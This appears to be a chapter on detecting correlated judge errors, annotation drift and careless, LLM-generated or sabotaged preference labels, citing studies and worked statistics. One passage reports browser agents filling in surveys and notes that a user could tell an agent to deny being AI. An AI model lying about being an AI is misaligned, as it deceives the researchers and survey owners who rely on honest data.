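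Language models are prone to making the same errors because they learn from similar data and developers often build several judges from the same base model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. In their human check, two of the older models together were no better than the stronger one alone. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two. Human reviewers can also share errors, for instance when the same instruction misleads all of them.

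Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, built a quality-control method around this problem. It starts from a label that somebody has already given, and at each step it chooses one of five actions:

- **Accept** the label and stop.
- **Inspect** it by asking another person or model whether the label is right.
- **Relabel** by asking for a fresh answer, which replaces the old label if the two differ.
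- **Arbitrate** by sending the comparison to a more reliable and more expensive judge, whose decision is final.
- **Leave it unresolved**, with no final label.

Each action carries a penalty, as does a wrong final label. In the main simulations, the penalty is 1 for an inspection, 3 for a new label, 8 for arbitration, 10 for leaving a comparison unresolved and 20 for a final error. In a version where mistakes matter more, the last two penalties are 20 and 80. The program calculates the possible results of up to six further inspections or new labels, picks the action with the lowest expected total penalty, and plans again after each result.

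To do this, it tracks a joint belief, which is a probability for each combination of whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is affecting the judges. The table uses the strengths from one of the researchers' examples, with a label that is 70% likely to be right and a 25% chance of a bias in its favour.

| Explanation | Probability at the start | Chance that an inspector approves | Probability after two approvals |
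|---|---|---|---|
| Label right, no bias | 52.5% | 73% | 56.6% |
| Label right, bias | 17.5% | 95% | 32.0% |
| Label wrong, no bias | 22.5% | 27% | 3.3% |
| Label wrong, bias | 7.5% | 73% | 8.1% |

After two approvals, the label is 88.6% likely to be right. Ignoring the bias would give 94.5%. The approvals almost rule out the explanation that the label is wrong and there is no bias. They don't help distinguish the first explanation from the last, because an inspector approves 73% of the time under both, so the first remains seven times as likely as the last.

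Yang and colleagues prove that this ratio never changes, however many inspections follow. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, the estimate settles at 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.075) = 87.5%. In the same situation, a method that assumes independent judges assigns ever higher probability to the wrong label. More inspections of the same kind cannot solve the problem, so the program has to use another approach.

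A fresh label can help if the bias affects it less. With the researchers' example values, a new label agrees with a right, unbiased label 77% of the time and with a wrong label that the bias favours 40% of the time, so agreement is evidence that the old label is right. JABER always adopts the new label when the two differ, which can be a mistake. After the two approvals above, the old label would still be about 70% likely to be right even if a new label contradicted it. The program would then have to pay for another new label or for arbitration to restore the old label.

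Tracking the chance that the label is right and the chance of bias separately isn't enough, because the best action also depends on how the two are related. Suppose both chances are 50%. In one case, the label is almost certainly either right without bias or wrong with bias. An inspection can't distinguish these two situations, so the best first action is to relabel, with an expected loss of 9.3 against 10.3 for inspecting. In the other case, the label is almost certainly either right with bias or wrong without it. An inspector would approve 95% of the time in one situation and 27% in the other, so inspecting is best, with an expected loss of 5.9 against 6.5.

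### How well JABER worked

In simulations with high penalties for errors, JABER's expected loss (the total penalty for checks, errors and unresolved cases) was on average 4.65% lower than that of a version that tracked the two probabilities separately. The reduction ranged from 0.6% to 13.2% across 25 settings. Planning several steps ahead lowered the loss by 10.05% compared with looking one step ahead, or by 3.40% when the penalties for errors were lower.

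These gains are modest, and the simulations favoured the method, because the data came from its own model of bias and the program was given the true strength of every effect. When Yang and colleagues generated the data from two somewhat different models, an advantage of 2.3% to 5.9% remained. A lower expected loss can also come with more wrong labels. In one setting with a low penalty for errors, JABER accepted a wrong label in 26% of cases, against 21% for the version with separate probabilities, because the extra mistakes added less to the loss than reduced checking took away.

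The researchers also ran the method with real language models on 40 factual claims from the FEVER dataset. They gave the inspecting and relabelling models the same background text, which was sometimes misleading, while the arbitrating model looked up its own evidence. JABER's loss was 2.67% lower than with separate probabilities and 16.99% lower than with one-step planning. None of the three versions made any errors, so the differences came entirely from fees. A fixed order of checks chosen in advance did exactly as well as JABER. When the penalties for errors and unresolved claims were lower, JABER's loss was 19% higher than with separate probabilities.

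Nearly all of this evidence comes from synthetic or factual data. JABER assumes that each comparison has one right label, so it cannot represent a contested comparison. The "unresolved" outcome comes closest, but the method penalizes it as a failure, even though a preference dataset may need to record split votes.

Two smaller tests are closer to preference labelling. LLMBar is a set of response pairs for testing how well models judge instruction-following. On its adversarial part, further judgements from language models supported the first choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. Such support would raise the probability that a label is right from 70% to only 70.1%. Accepting the first label cost less than asking again.

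The other test used ratings of how relevant a document is to a search. Further judgements supported correct labels 17 points more often than wrong ones, so they helped to find errors. But replacement labels from the same source were wrong more often than the originals. A judge can therefore be good enough to flag wrong labels but not to correct them, which is another reason to be careful about flipping labels automatically.

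### Measuring what an approval is worth

A project does not need JABER to find out whether its judges share errors. It can take comparisons with settled labels, reverse half of the labels, and ask each judge whether the label shown is right. The number that matters is

new odds = old odds × (share of right labels approved / share of wrong labels approved)

A team using two judges should measure how often both approve a right label and how often both approve a wrong one. Suppose each judge approves 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. If they err independently, both will approve 64% of the right labels and 4% of the wrong ones. Joint approval then multiplies the odds that a label is right by 16, raising a 70% probability to 97%. If their errors are correlated, so that both approve 75% of the right labels and 15% of the wrong ones, the odds are multiplied by 5 and the probability rises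 to 92%. Testing the judges on about 200 reversed labels is enough to tell a 4% joint approval rate from a 15% one.

The choice of test comparisons matters as much as their number. Comparisons with settled labels are usually easy, and judges that make different mistakes on easy pairs may make the same ones on hard pairs. The test should include many pairs in which the worse response is longer, more confident or better formatted, or comes from the same model family as the judge. If two judges approve the same wrong labels on those pairs, the second opinion should come from a different model family or from a person working blind.

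## Detecting change across batches, staff and instructions

Any measurement of annotators or judges describes only the weeks in which it was taken. In a long project, the manager also needs to know whether quality has changed since then, and a single agreement figure for the whole project can hide a decline. In this example, every weekly batch has 200 overlap items.

| Batch | Agreement in this batch | Agreement in all batches so far |
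|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| 6 | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 7 | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| 8 | 63.0% | 72.1% |

Agreement in the latest batch is 11 points lower than in the first, but agreement pooled across all batches has fallen by only 2 points, which is within its margin of error. The longer the project runs, the less one bad batch can move the pooled figure.

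In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The pooled kappa was 0.76, which is excellent on a common scale. But kappa was 0.92 in the first batch and 0.60 in the seventh, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.64 between the fourth and fifth alone. They recommend that every project publish kappa for each batch.

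### Four changes that look alike

A fall in agreement like the one in batch 8 has at least four possible causes. Annotators may have grown tired, or learned to notice things they used to miss. New annotators may have replaced experienced ones. The company may have revised its instructions. Or newer models may be writing responses that are closer in quality, so equally careful annotators disagree more often.

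Three tools help to separate these causes. The first is an anchor set, a group of comparisons that annotators label again in every batch. Its prompts and responses never change, so closer pairs cannot explain a change in its labels. The second is a separate record of each annotator's results over time. The third is a fixed sample of prompts that the project gives to every new model to get new responses.

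| Cause | Anchor set | Each annotator's series | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or learning | Labels change | People change at different rates | Usually gradual |
| New staff | Overall results change | Steady for those who stayed | When people join or leave |
| Revised instructions | Labels change where the new rule applies | People change together | When the new version appears |
| Closer pairs | No change | Agreement falls on new comparisons only | When a new model arrives |

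Suppose agreement on ordinary overlap items falls from 74% to 66%, while agreement on the anchor set stays at 74%. The annotators are probably working as before, and the new comparisons are harder. If agreement has also fallen on the stable prompts, the responses have become closer. If it hasn't, the project has probably started using harder prompts.

New staff can lower average agreement without anyone getting worse. If experienced annotators match the usual label on 80% of the anchor set and newcomers on 70%, the average falls from 79% to 75% when the share of newcomers rises from 10% to 50%. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) advises that crowd work may need full quality checks throughout because turnover is high, while a stable team may need fewer as it proves reliable.

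Companies sometimes change the labels on purpose. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta chat model that began to overuse emoji. Meta then adjusted its annotation guidelines and training data for the next versions. After such a change, the labels on an anchor set should shift against emoji. If they do not, the annotators may not have read the new guidelines.

The anchor set also needs a check on which responses annotators prefer, because agreement can stay the same while everyone's standard moves. If 60% of annotators prefer the longer response, two chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. If only 40% prefer it a month later, the rate is still 52%, although the majority has reversed. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that distressing material and poor working conditions could cause such a shared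 shift, for example towards responses that offer immediate emotional validation, but they have not measured it. In their model, if 20% of labels come from strained annotators whose preferences have moved by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves by 3 points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the error.

A simple test for direction is to count the anchor labels that have changed each way. Suppose the same annotators relabel 300 anchor comparisons and change 60 of their answers. If 42 changes favour the shorter response and 18 favour the longer one, then

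z = (42 − 18) / √(42 + 18) = 3.1

Random inconsistency alone would produce a difference this large in about one case in 500. A 31 to 29 split in the changes would have shown only that people are inconsistent.

Annotators' own impressions are a poor substitute for per-batch counts. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged whether uses of "rather than" in academic papers annoyed them. One felt increasingly annoyed as the work went on, but marked 11.5% of uses in recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. The other's rate was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second, which suggests a different standard on a different day instead of gradual fatigue.

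### How an anchor set wears out

Anchor comparisons become less useful as annotators get to know them. If annotators recognise half the set and repeat their earlier answers, a real shift of 10 points will appear as 5. Old responses can also stand out for their dated style, and annotators may then treat them differently from ordinary work. After a year, the set may contain few pairs as close in quality as those the project now collects.

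Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend relabelling a few items from the training batch before each new batch. This takes little effort, but their annotators had discussed the training tweets, so they were likely to remember the agreed answers. Comparisons that nobody has discussed are better ones to repeat. They should cover the project's main topics and include close pairs, because labels on obvious pairs seldom change.

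Rotating the anchor comparisons keeps annotators from becoming familiar with them as quickly. A project with 600 comparisons can split them into six groups and use one group a week, so that each comparison returns every six weeks. It can also replace a tenth of the set at a time, labelling the old and new comparisons in the same batch so that the two series can be joined. As a further check, annotators can label a reserve set at the start and not see it again until they relabel it six months later. If the reserve's labels have shifted more than those of the regular anchor set, familiarity with the regular set has probably been hiding drift.

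### Reading a control chart

Agreement varies from week to week by chance, and a control chart shows how much variation to expect. The manager takes a baseline a from a stable period, leaving out the calibration weeks, and draws limits at

a ± 3 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

where n is the number of overlap items per batch. With a baseline of 74% and 200 items, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the limits are about 65% and 83%. In the opening example, the 70% in batch 7 is unremarkable, but the 63% in batch 8 needs an explanation. A result above 83% needs one too, since annotators may have started to copy one another or to follow a simple rule.

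These limits are too narrow if the same pairs of annotators label many of the items. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction, the design effect, which multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. If ten pairs of annotators label 20 items each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The standard error rises to 4.3 points and the limits widen to about 61% and 87%, so batch 8 would no longer trigger an alarm. Nobody has measured ρ for preference annotators, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, but a project can compare the scatter of its own stable batches with the 3.1 points that the formula predicts.

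### Catching smaller, lasting shifts

A control chart judges each batch separately, so it is slow to detect a modest decline. If true agreement falls from 74% to 69% and stays there, each batch has only about a 10% chance of falling below the lower limit, and the alarm takes ten weeks on average. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls:

new total = old total + (baseline − allowance) − this week's agreement

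If the total falls below zero, the manager resets it to zero. The allowance is usually half the shift the manager wants to detect. For a 5-point shift it is 2.5 points, so each week the total grows by the amount that agreement falls short of 71.5%. The manager investigates when the total reaches 10 points.

| Week after the fall | Agreement | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
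| 2 | 68% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 67% | 4.5 | 10.0 |

The total reaches 10 in the fourth week, although no single result was below 65%. With these settings, a CUSUM detects a 5-point fall after about five weeks on average and gives fewer false alarms than the lower limit of the ordinary chart. The ordinary chart is useful for detecting a sudden collapse, so a project can run both. The CUSUM also helps to date a change, since the shift probably began soon after the total was last zero.

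### False alarms

With three-sigma limits, a single steady series gives a false alarm about once in 370 weeks. A project that tracks four measures for each of 50 annotators has 200 series, so it will have a false alarm about every two weeks. With two-sigma limits, it would have about nine a week. If each takes two hours to investigate, that is 18 hours of wasted work a week, and managers who keep finding nothing may stop looking. An unnecessary warning can also do harm, because it may lead an annotator who was working well to change a sound standard.

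*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu and Xiong, 2016) describes a method for finding annotators who favour one position when they compare items in pairs. The method limits the expected share of flagged annotators who are unbiased. With a limit of 10%, a list of 20 flagged annotators should include no more than about two unbiased ones, on average. A manager can then review the list without assuming that everyone on it is biased.

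Series for individual annotators are also noisy. With 20 overlap items a week, the standard error is about 10 points and the lower three-sigma limit is 45%, so a weekly chart will miss almost all but very large drops in agreement. It is better to combine several weeks of data or use a CUSUM for individuals, and to keep the weekly chart for the whole batch.

Fixed thresholds don't account for chance. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), crowd workers ranked summaries, and the researchers checked Krippendorff's alpha after every 20 completed samples and sent a reminder of the standard whenever alpha fell below 0.70. Frequent checks can catch problems early, but a group whose true alpha is 0.72 would often receive a reminder by chance. The final alphas were all at least 0.70, but the reminders and exclusions were designed to produce that result, so the final alphas are weak evidence that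 quality was high throughout.

### Simultaneous labels in the Setswana study

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor of their falling kappa was the time between the first and last label on a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
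| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

The agreement rates follow from the study's version of kappa, which assumes 20% chance agreement among five labels. The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpretations. They recommend short deadlines and, where possible, sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets together.

The near-perfect figure needs another explanation. Many of the tweets were hard to classify as negative or neutral, and annotators who worked within the same hour, but more than a minute apart, agreed only 84% of the time. Independent annotators would also be unlikely to stay within a minute of each other. If each person's time per tweet varies by 10 seconds, two people who start together will typically be a minute apart after 18 tweets. Staying together over hundreds of tweets suggests that the students coordinated their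 work, whether by discussing the answers, copying them or keeping pace. The annotation tool did not show them one another's labels, but it could not stop them from talking.

Abdulmumin and colleagues did not test for copying. One test would compare simultaneous and separate labels within the same batch, because the earliest batches had both the shortest gaps and the highest kappa. A better test would have people working alone relabel a random sample of the 901 tweets. If agreement fell to about 80%, the original 98% would reflect contact between the annotators rather than better judgement. In that case, part of the apparent decline would come from the students starting to work independently, and the later, lower figures would be more accurate. Without the 901 tweets, the pooled kappa is about 0.68.

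The study also reports that annotators' average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But runs also occur by chance, with an expected average length of 1 / (1 − Σp²), where p is each label's share. This is 1.6 for the study's dataset, and a batch with more neutral tweets would have longer runs even if annotators paid full attention. For preference labels recorded by screen position, with the two responses in random order, it is 2.0. A manager should therefore compare the observed runs with those in a shuffled order of the same labels.

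Labeling speed was not a useful warning sign. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop happened while kappa was stable.

### Other evidence of drift

Annotators' attention can fail within a single session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their session, and nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks. If everyone had a steady accuracy of 95%, chance would produce only one or two such falls, so most of them are probably real. One worker, who answered nine of ten attention checks correctly, briefly dropped to about 15% accuracy and then recovered. But the 18 workers are only 0.7% of the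 total, and the task had right answers, unlike many preference tasks. The paper's main experiments, on when a model should hand a case to a person, used simulated experts.

Annotators can also change through learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label manipulation techniques in 30 dialogues each, then in about 175 others, and then in the first 30 again. The annotators changed many of their own earlier answers and worked faster, and the experts listed an average of 3.27 consequences of the manipulation per dialogue, up from 2.28. Agreement between annotators barely changed, with alpha rising from 0.319 to 0.327, so a chart of agreement alone would have shown almost none of this.

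Over longer periods, even an expert may apply the same categories differently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each segment. The expert did this three times for each myth, between five weeks and ten months apart. The boundaries were fairly consistent (kappa 0.47 to 0.73), but the labels were much less so (0.17 to 0.29). The expert had invented the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it is an unlikely cause. A study of one expert and three runs cannot show how common such changes are.

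The effect of staffing is clearest in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Agreement between annotators (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches under the same guidelines. The researchers attribute this mainly to which of the five annotators worked on each batch, rather than the batch's content.

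These studies show that people can change in ways an average hides. None of them concerns preference labels, so they don't show how often annotators comparing AI responses change in this way, or by how much.

### Evidence from preference data

The best-documented change in preference data is in *Llama 2*, where the share of response pairs rated close in quality grew over time. Meta attributes this to improvements in its models, but it was also adding annotators at the same time. Its published figures do not separate the two effects, though an anchor set could have done so.

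Nie and colleagues compare batches more directly. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies from Meta's chat characters, and Meta retrained its reward model each time a new batch arrived. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on completed conversations.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
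| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The first model did little better than chance on later batches, but the December model handled all four batches about equally well. This suggests that the old and new labels do not contradict each other very much, and that the first model more likely struggled with new kinds of conversation and new responses than with a change in annotators' standards. Nie and colleagues credit this consistency to their decision to keep the guidelines mostly unchanged, though they did not compare it with a project whose guidelines changed. A large model may also learn to recognise each batch by its content and apply a different standard to it, so it could do well on all four batches even if the standards had changed.

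The table also shows why a reward model's accuracy on new data is a poor measure of drift. Accuracy fell by 15 points between September and October, but the labels may have been just as good. Only relabeling old comparisons can distinguish a change in the annotators from a change in the material.

### Records that make repair possible

A manager who finds a change can repair the data only if each label comes with enough information to trace it.

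| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Instruction version | Finding every label made under an old rule |
| Annotator | Rechecking one person's work, and separating turnover from drift |
| Time of the label | Dating the start of a problem, and finding suspicious gaps or runs |
| Models that wrote the responses | Separating closer pairs from changes in judgement |
| Every label change, with its author, date and reason | Undoing a correction that turns out to be wrong |

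Each label should be recorded with the version of the instructions that the annotator saw. If a new version came out on Monday and an annotator first opened it on Thursday, that annotator's labels from the three days in between follow the old version. The version of the labelling interface should be recorded in the same way, since the interface may change when the instructions don't. Corrections should be logged without overwriting the original label, because later reviewers may disagree with them.

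Shared datasets often lack these records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps, but annotator IDs are less reliably available, and details of workload or earlier tasks are usually absent. A project can replace names with codes before sharing its data. Mou and colleagues warn that records of someone's accuracy over time could also be used to monitor individual workers, so access should be limited to quality checks.

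### Relabelling, reweighting and retiring old batches

Relabelling makes sense when a new rule makes many old labels wrong and the records show which comparisons it affects. A small sample can settle whether to relabel before the project pays for more labels. Suppose a company starts to prefer shorter answers. Without seeing the old labels, current annotators relabel 200 old comparisons whose responses differ greatly in length and 200 whose responses are about equally long. The label changes in 44% of the first group and 27% of the second. If annotators normally agree 74% of the time, ordinary disagreement would change about 26% of labels, which is close to the rate in the second group. The difference of 17 points between the groups has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the company should relabel the comparisons whose responses differ greatly in length and leave the rest. At $0.50 a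 label, relabelling 3,000 comparisons would cost $1,500.

If one annotator's work has declined and the company has changed nothing, it needs to relabel only that person's work from the affected period. Relabelling old batches doesn't help if the newer pairs are just closer in quality, because the old labels weren't wrong.

Reweighting suits gradual changes that affect the whole dataset. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO by giving each label a weight that shrinks with its age. With a discount of 0.95 per week, a label keeps about half its weight after 13 weeks and 7% after a year. This method needs only a timestamp for each label, but it discounts old labels even on factual questions whose answers have not changed. It also handles sudden changes of instructions poorly, since labels made the day before and the day after get almost the same weight.

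A batch can also be too old for one use but still good for another. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta trained its reward models on all the preference data available in each round, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Preferences between a model's own outputs train it best, as Lambert notes, so a project may retire old comparisons from DPO even if every label is correct. Retiring a batch completely is more reasonable when some of its labels are unreliable and missing records make it impossible to identify the bad ones.

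Before retiring a batch, a project can train one reward model with it and one without, then test both on recent comparisons. Each test comparison should have several labels, because a test on single labels could miss a real difference between the models. When Nie and colleagues trained reward models on new preference data, accuracy on single labels barely changed, from 59.0% to between 58.9% and 60.2%, but accuracy on comparisons where three annotators all agreed rose from 66.8% to about 71%. A test on unanimous comparisons, however, gives little information about accuracy on contested ones.

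## Detecting careless, machine-made and manipulated labels

Some annotators don't try to do good work, and may choose labels at random or get them from a chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported in September for the news site 404 Media that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

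Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment to 404 Media.

According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers checking for AI use are not allowed to run AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. They are told to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. Contractors said the signs include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Cox's article gives no figures on how often these signs identify the right person.

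A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, said they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst response. Sabotage does more damage than random labeling, which adds no information. If careful annotators choose the more popular response 80% of the time, a person who picks the less popular response 80% of the time cancels out one of them. Repeat items would expose the random choices but not the sabotage, which can be perfectly consistent. Known-answer items would expose both.

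Working conditions may explain some of this behaviour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training, and the report describes unclear evaluation standards. These accounts don't prove that time pressure leads people to use AI, but a manager who finds many rushed labels should check the time allowance before blaming the annotators.

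### Behavioural signals and honest explanations

Software can record how people work as well as what they choose. Every common warning sign has an honest explanation.

| Signal | Possible misconduct | Honest explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast labels | Clicking without reading | Experience, or an obvious error near the start of a response | Compare with the same person's times on pairs of similar length and difficulty |
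| One side wins too often | Clicking the same button out of habit | Software that does not shuffle the responses properly | Check whether colleagues' labels lean the same way |
| The longer response nearly always wins | Judging by length alone | Instructions that reward detail, or a real taste for it | Add pairs in which the longer response is padded with repetition |
| The same written reasons recur | Copying from a colleague or an LLM | Stock phrases from the instructions, or many pairs with the same flaw | Check whether each reason mentions something specific to its pair |

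Reading time gives a rough lower limit on how long careful labeling takes. At 240 words a minute, two 400-word responses take 3.3 minutes to read. An annotator who submits a label after ten seconds probably did not read both responses in full, but may have stopped at a false statement in the first line. If the project allows only three minutes for such pairs, nearly all annotators will fall below the limit and look suspicious.

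Honest annotators can also produce strange-looking records by chance. Suppose 1,000 of them each label 100 comparisons, and the order of the responses is random and doesn't affect their choices. About 57 will still choose the same side at least 60 times.

There is little good evidence that fast completion indicates AI use, though researchers often treat it as a sign. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed LLM-written text in their crowdsourced data. Of these, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign, and the same number named an AI-like writing style. But in an experiment, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that suspected LLM users were slower, taking a median of 607 seconds compared with 372 for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't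 support the idea that AI users finish early. Fast completion may be better evidence of carelessness than of AI use.

Xu and Malkin paid 250 people in the United States to complete a survey about drones, and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected a participant of using an LLM if the participant copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. 8% of participants on Prolific met this standard, compared with 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk).

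The researchers could not confirm who had used an LLM. Of the 46 suspects in their main analysis, 41 came from MTurk, so differences between suspects and others may partly be differences between the two platforms. Using frequent tab switching to flag people matched the researchers' suspicions in 80% of cases, compared with 77% if nobody had been flagged.

Only 67% of the suspected LLM users in Xu and Malkin's study passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although all the LLMs the researchers tried answered it correctly. The researchers think some people used an LLM for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. In preference data, an annotator could choose a label at random and paste in a fluent, LLM-written reason for it.

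Restricting copying did not stop participants from using LLMs. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27% of participants still used an LLM, and 29% gave useless or unrelated answers. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI coincided with a drop in suspected AI users from four in 50 to none, which could be due to chance.

Browser agents, AI systems that operate websites for a user, may leave different traces. Xu and Malkin ran three of them on the survey 270 times in February 2026. Gemini refused every time, and Claude refused whenever the survey asked for answers without AI. Agents completed 63 surveys and acknowledged being AI when asked in 61 of them. A direct question is therefore worth including, though a user could tell an agent to lie, and newer agents may behave differently. People were less forthcoming. All 150 Prolific participants denied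 using AI.

Most of these signals depend on written answers. A preference label may need only one click, so an annotator can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot and click its choice without pasting anything.

### Scoring what a label adds to an LLM's answer

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a check that uses only the labels. It belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score people by how well their answers predict other people's. Ordinary peer prediction works badly when many annotators copy the same LLM, because their labels predict one another very well. The new method measures how much two annotators agree beyond what the LLM's labels can explain. For a choice between two responses, it works like this:

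1. An LLM labels the comparisons, and the manager groups them by the LLM's choice.
2. Within each group, a program counts how often an annotator's label matches a randomly chosen colleague's label on the same comparison.
3. It subtracts how often the annotator's label on one comparison matches a colleague's label on a different comparison from the same group.
4. It averages the results, giving more weight to the larger group.

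The formula is

score = Σ P(k) × [P(match on same comparison | k) − P(match on different comparisons | k)]

where k is the LLM's label and P(k) is the share of comparisons that received it. For graded labels, two grades count as a match if they occur together on the same comparison more often than chance would predict.

Suppose the LLM prefers response A in every comparison in a group. Two careful annotators both choose A on 60% of the comparisons and both choose B on 20%, so they match on 80%. They disagree on the rest, with each choosing A half the time. Each therefore chooses A 70% of the time overall, and their labels on different comparisons match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. The score is the difference between the two match rates, 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. An annotator who copies the LLM always chooses A. This matches a careful annotator's label 70% of the time, whether the two labels are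 for the same comparison or different ones, so the score is zero. An annotator who copies the LLM on a random half of the comparisons and labels the rest carefully scores 0.11.

A careful annotator who independently reaches the LLM's choice on every comparison also scores zero, like someone who copied it. If they instead disagree with the LLM on 10% of comparisons, and colleagues disagree with it on 60% of those and 30% of all comparisons, they score 2 × (0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.06. An average annotator who copied the LLM on 73% of comparisons would get the same score. An annotator with unusual tastes can also score near zero, because colleagues do not share their disagreements with the LLM. The score therefore measures what someone's labels add to the LLM's, and only indirectly measures their effort.

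### When the scoring works

The strongest guarantee covers any kind of cheating, including blending one's own opinion with an LLM's. It requires that once the manager's LLM label is known, a cheat's LLM label adds almost no information about the true answer or about other cheats' labels. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition and found that it generally fails. Even when they compared separate runs of the same model, one run's labels were still related to human labels after accounting for another run's.

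A weaker condition is enough to catch people who work honestly on some comparisons and copy or guess on the rest. Given the manager's LLM labels, careful people's labels must predict each other better than copied labels predict either careful people's labels or other copied labels. This condition generally held when the manager and the people copying used the same model. If the manager does not know which model to use, the researchers suggest scoring each person against several models and keeping the lowest score. This can lower honest people's scores too, so the pass mark needs adjusting. The method also assumes that all annotators behave alike when they make an effort, which is doubtful for matters of taste.

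The researchers tested the method on two datasets. In the first, five MTurk workers judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. The second was MultiPref, where two of the four annotators on each comparison were experts. The researchers treated the original labels as careful work and replaced some annotators with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of annotators copied an LLM on every item, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label.

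The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original annotator scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat when the cheats used GPT-4. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with others | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Peer prediction without LLM labels | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
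| Peer prediction with LLM labels | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Using the LLM's labels made little difference on the social media comments but a large difference on the preference data. It also made failure less likely. In the worst tenth of simulated crowds, the method using LLM labels scored 0.77 or below on preferences, while the older methods scored 0.45 or below, which means they ranked cheats above genuine annotators more often than not. LLM labels for only half the comparisons were enough to beat ordinary peer prediction in nearly every case tested.

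However, 0.85 is too low to justify accusing an individual. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of careful annotators would catch only about 43% of cheats. The average MultiPref annotator labelled about 180 comparisons. If each of those labels were checked against one colleague's, the score of 0.22 would have a margin of error of about 0.09.

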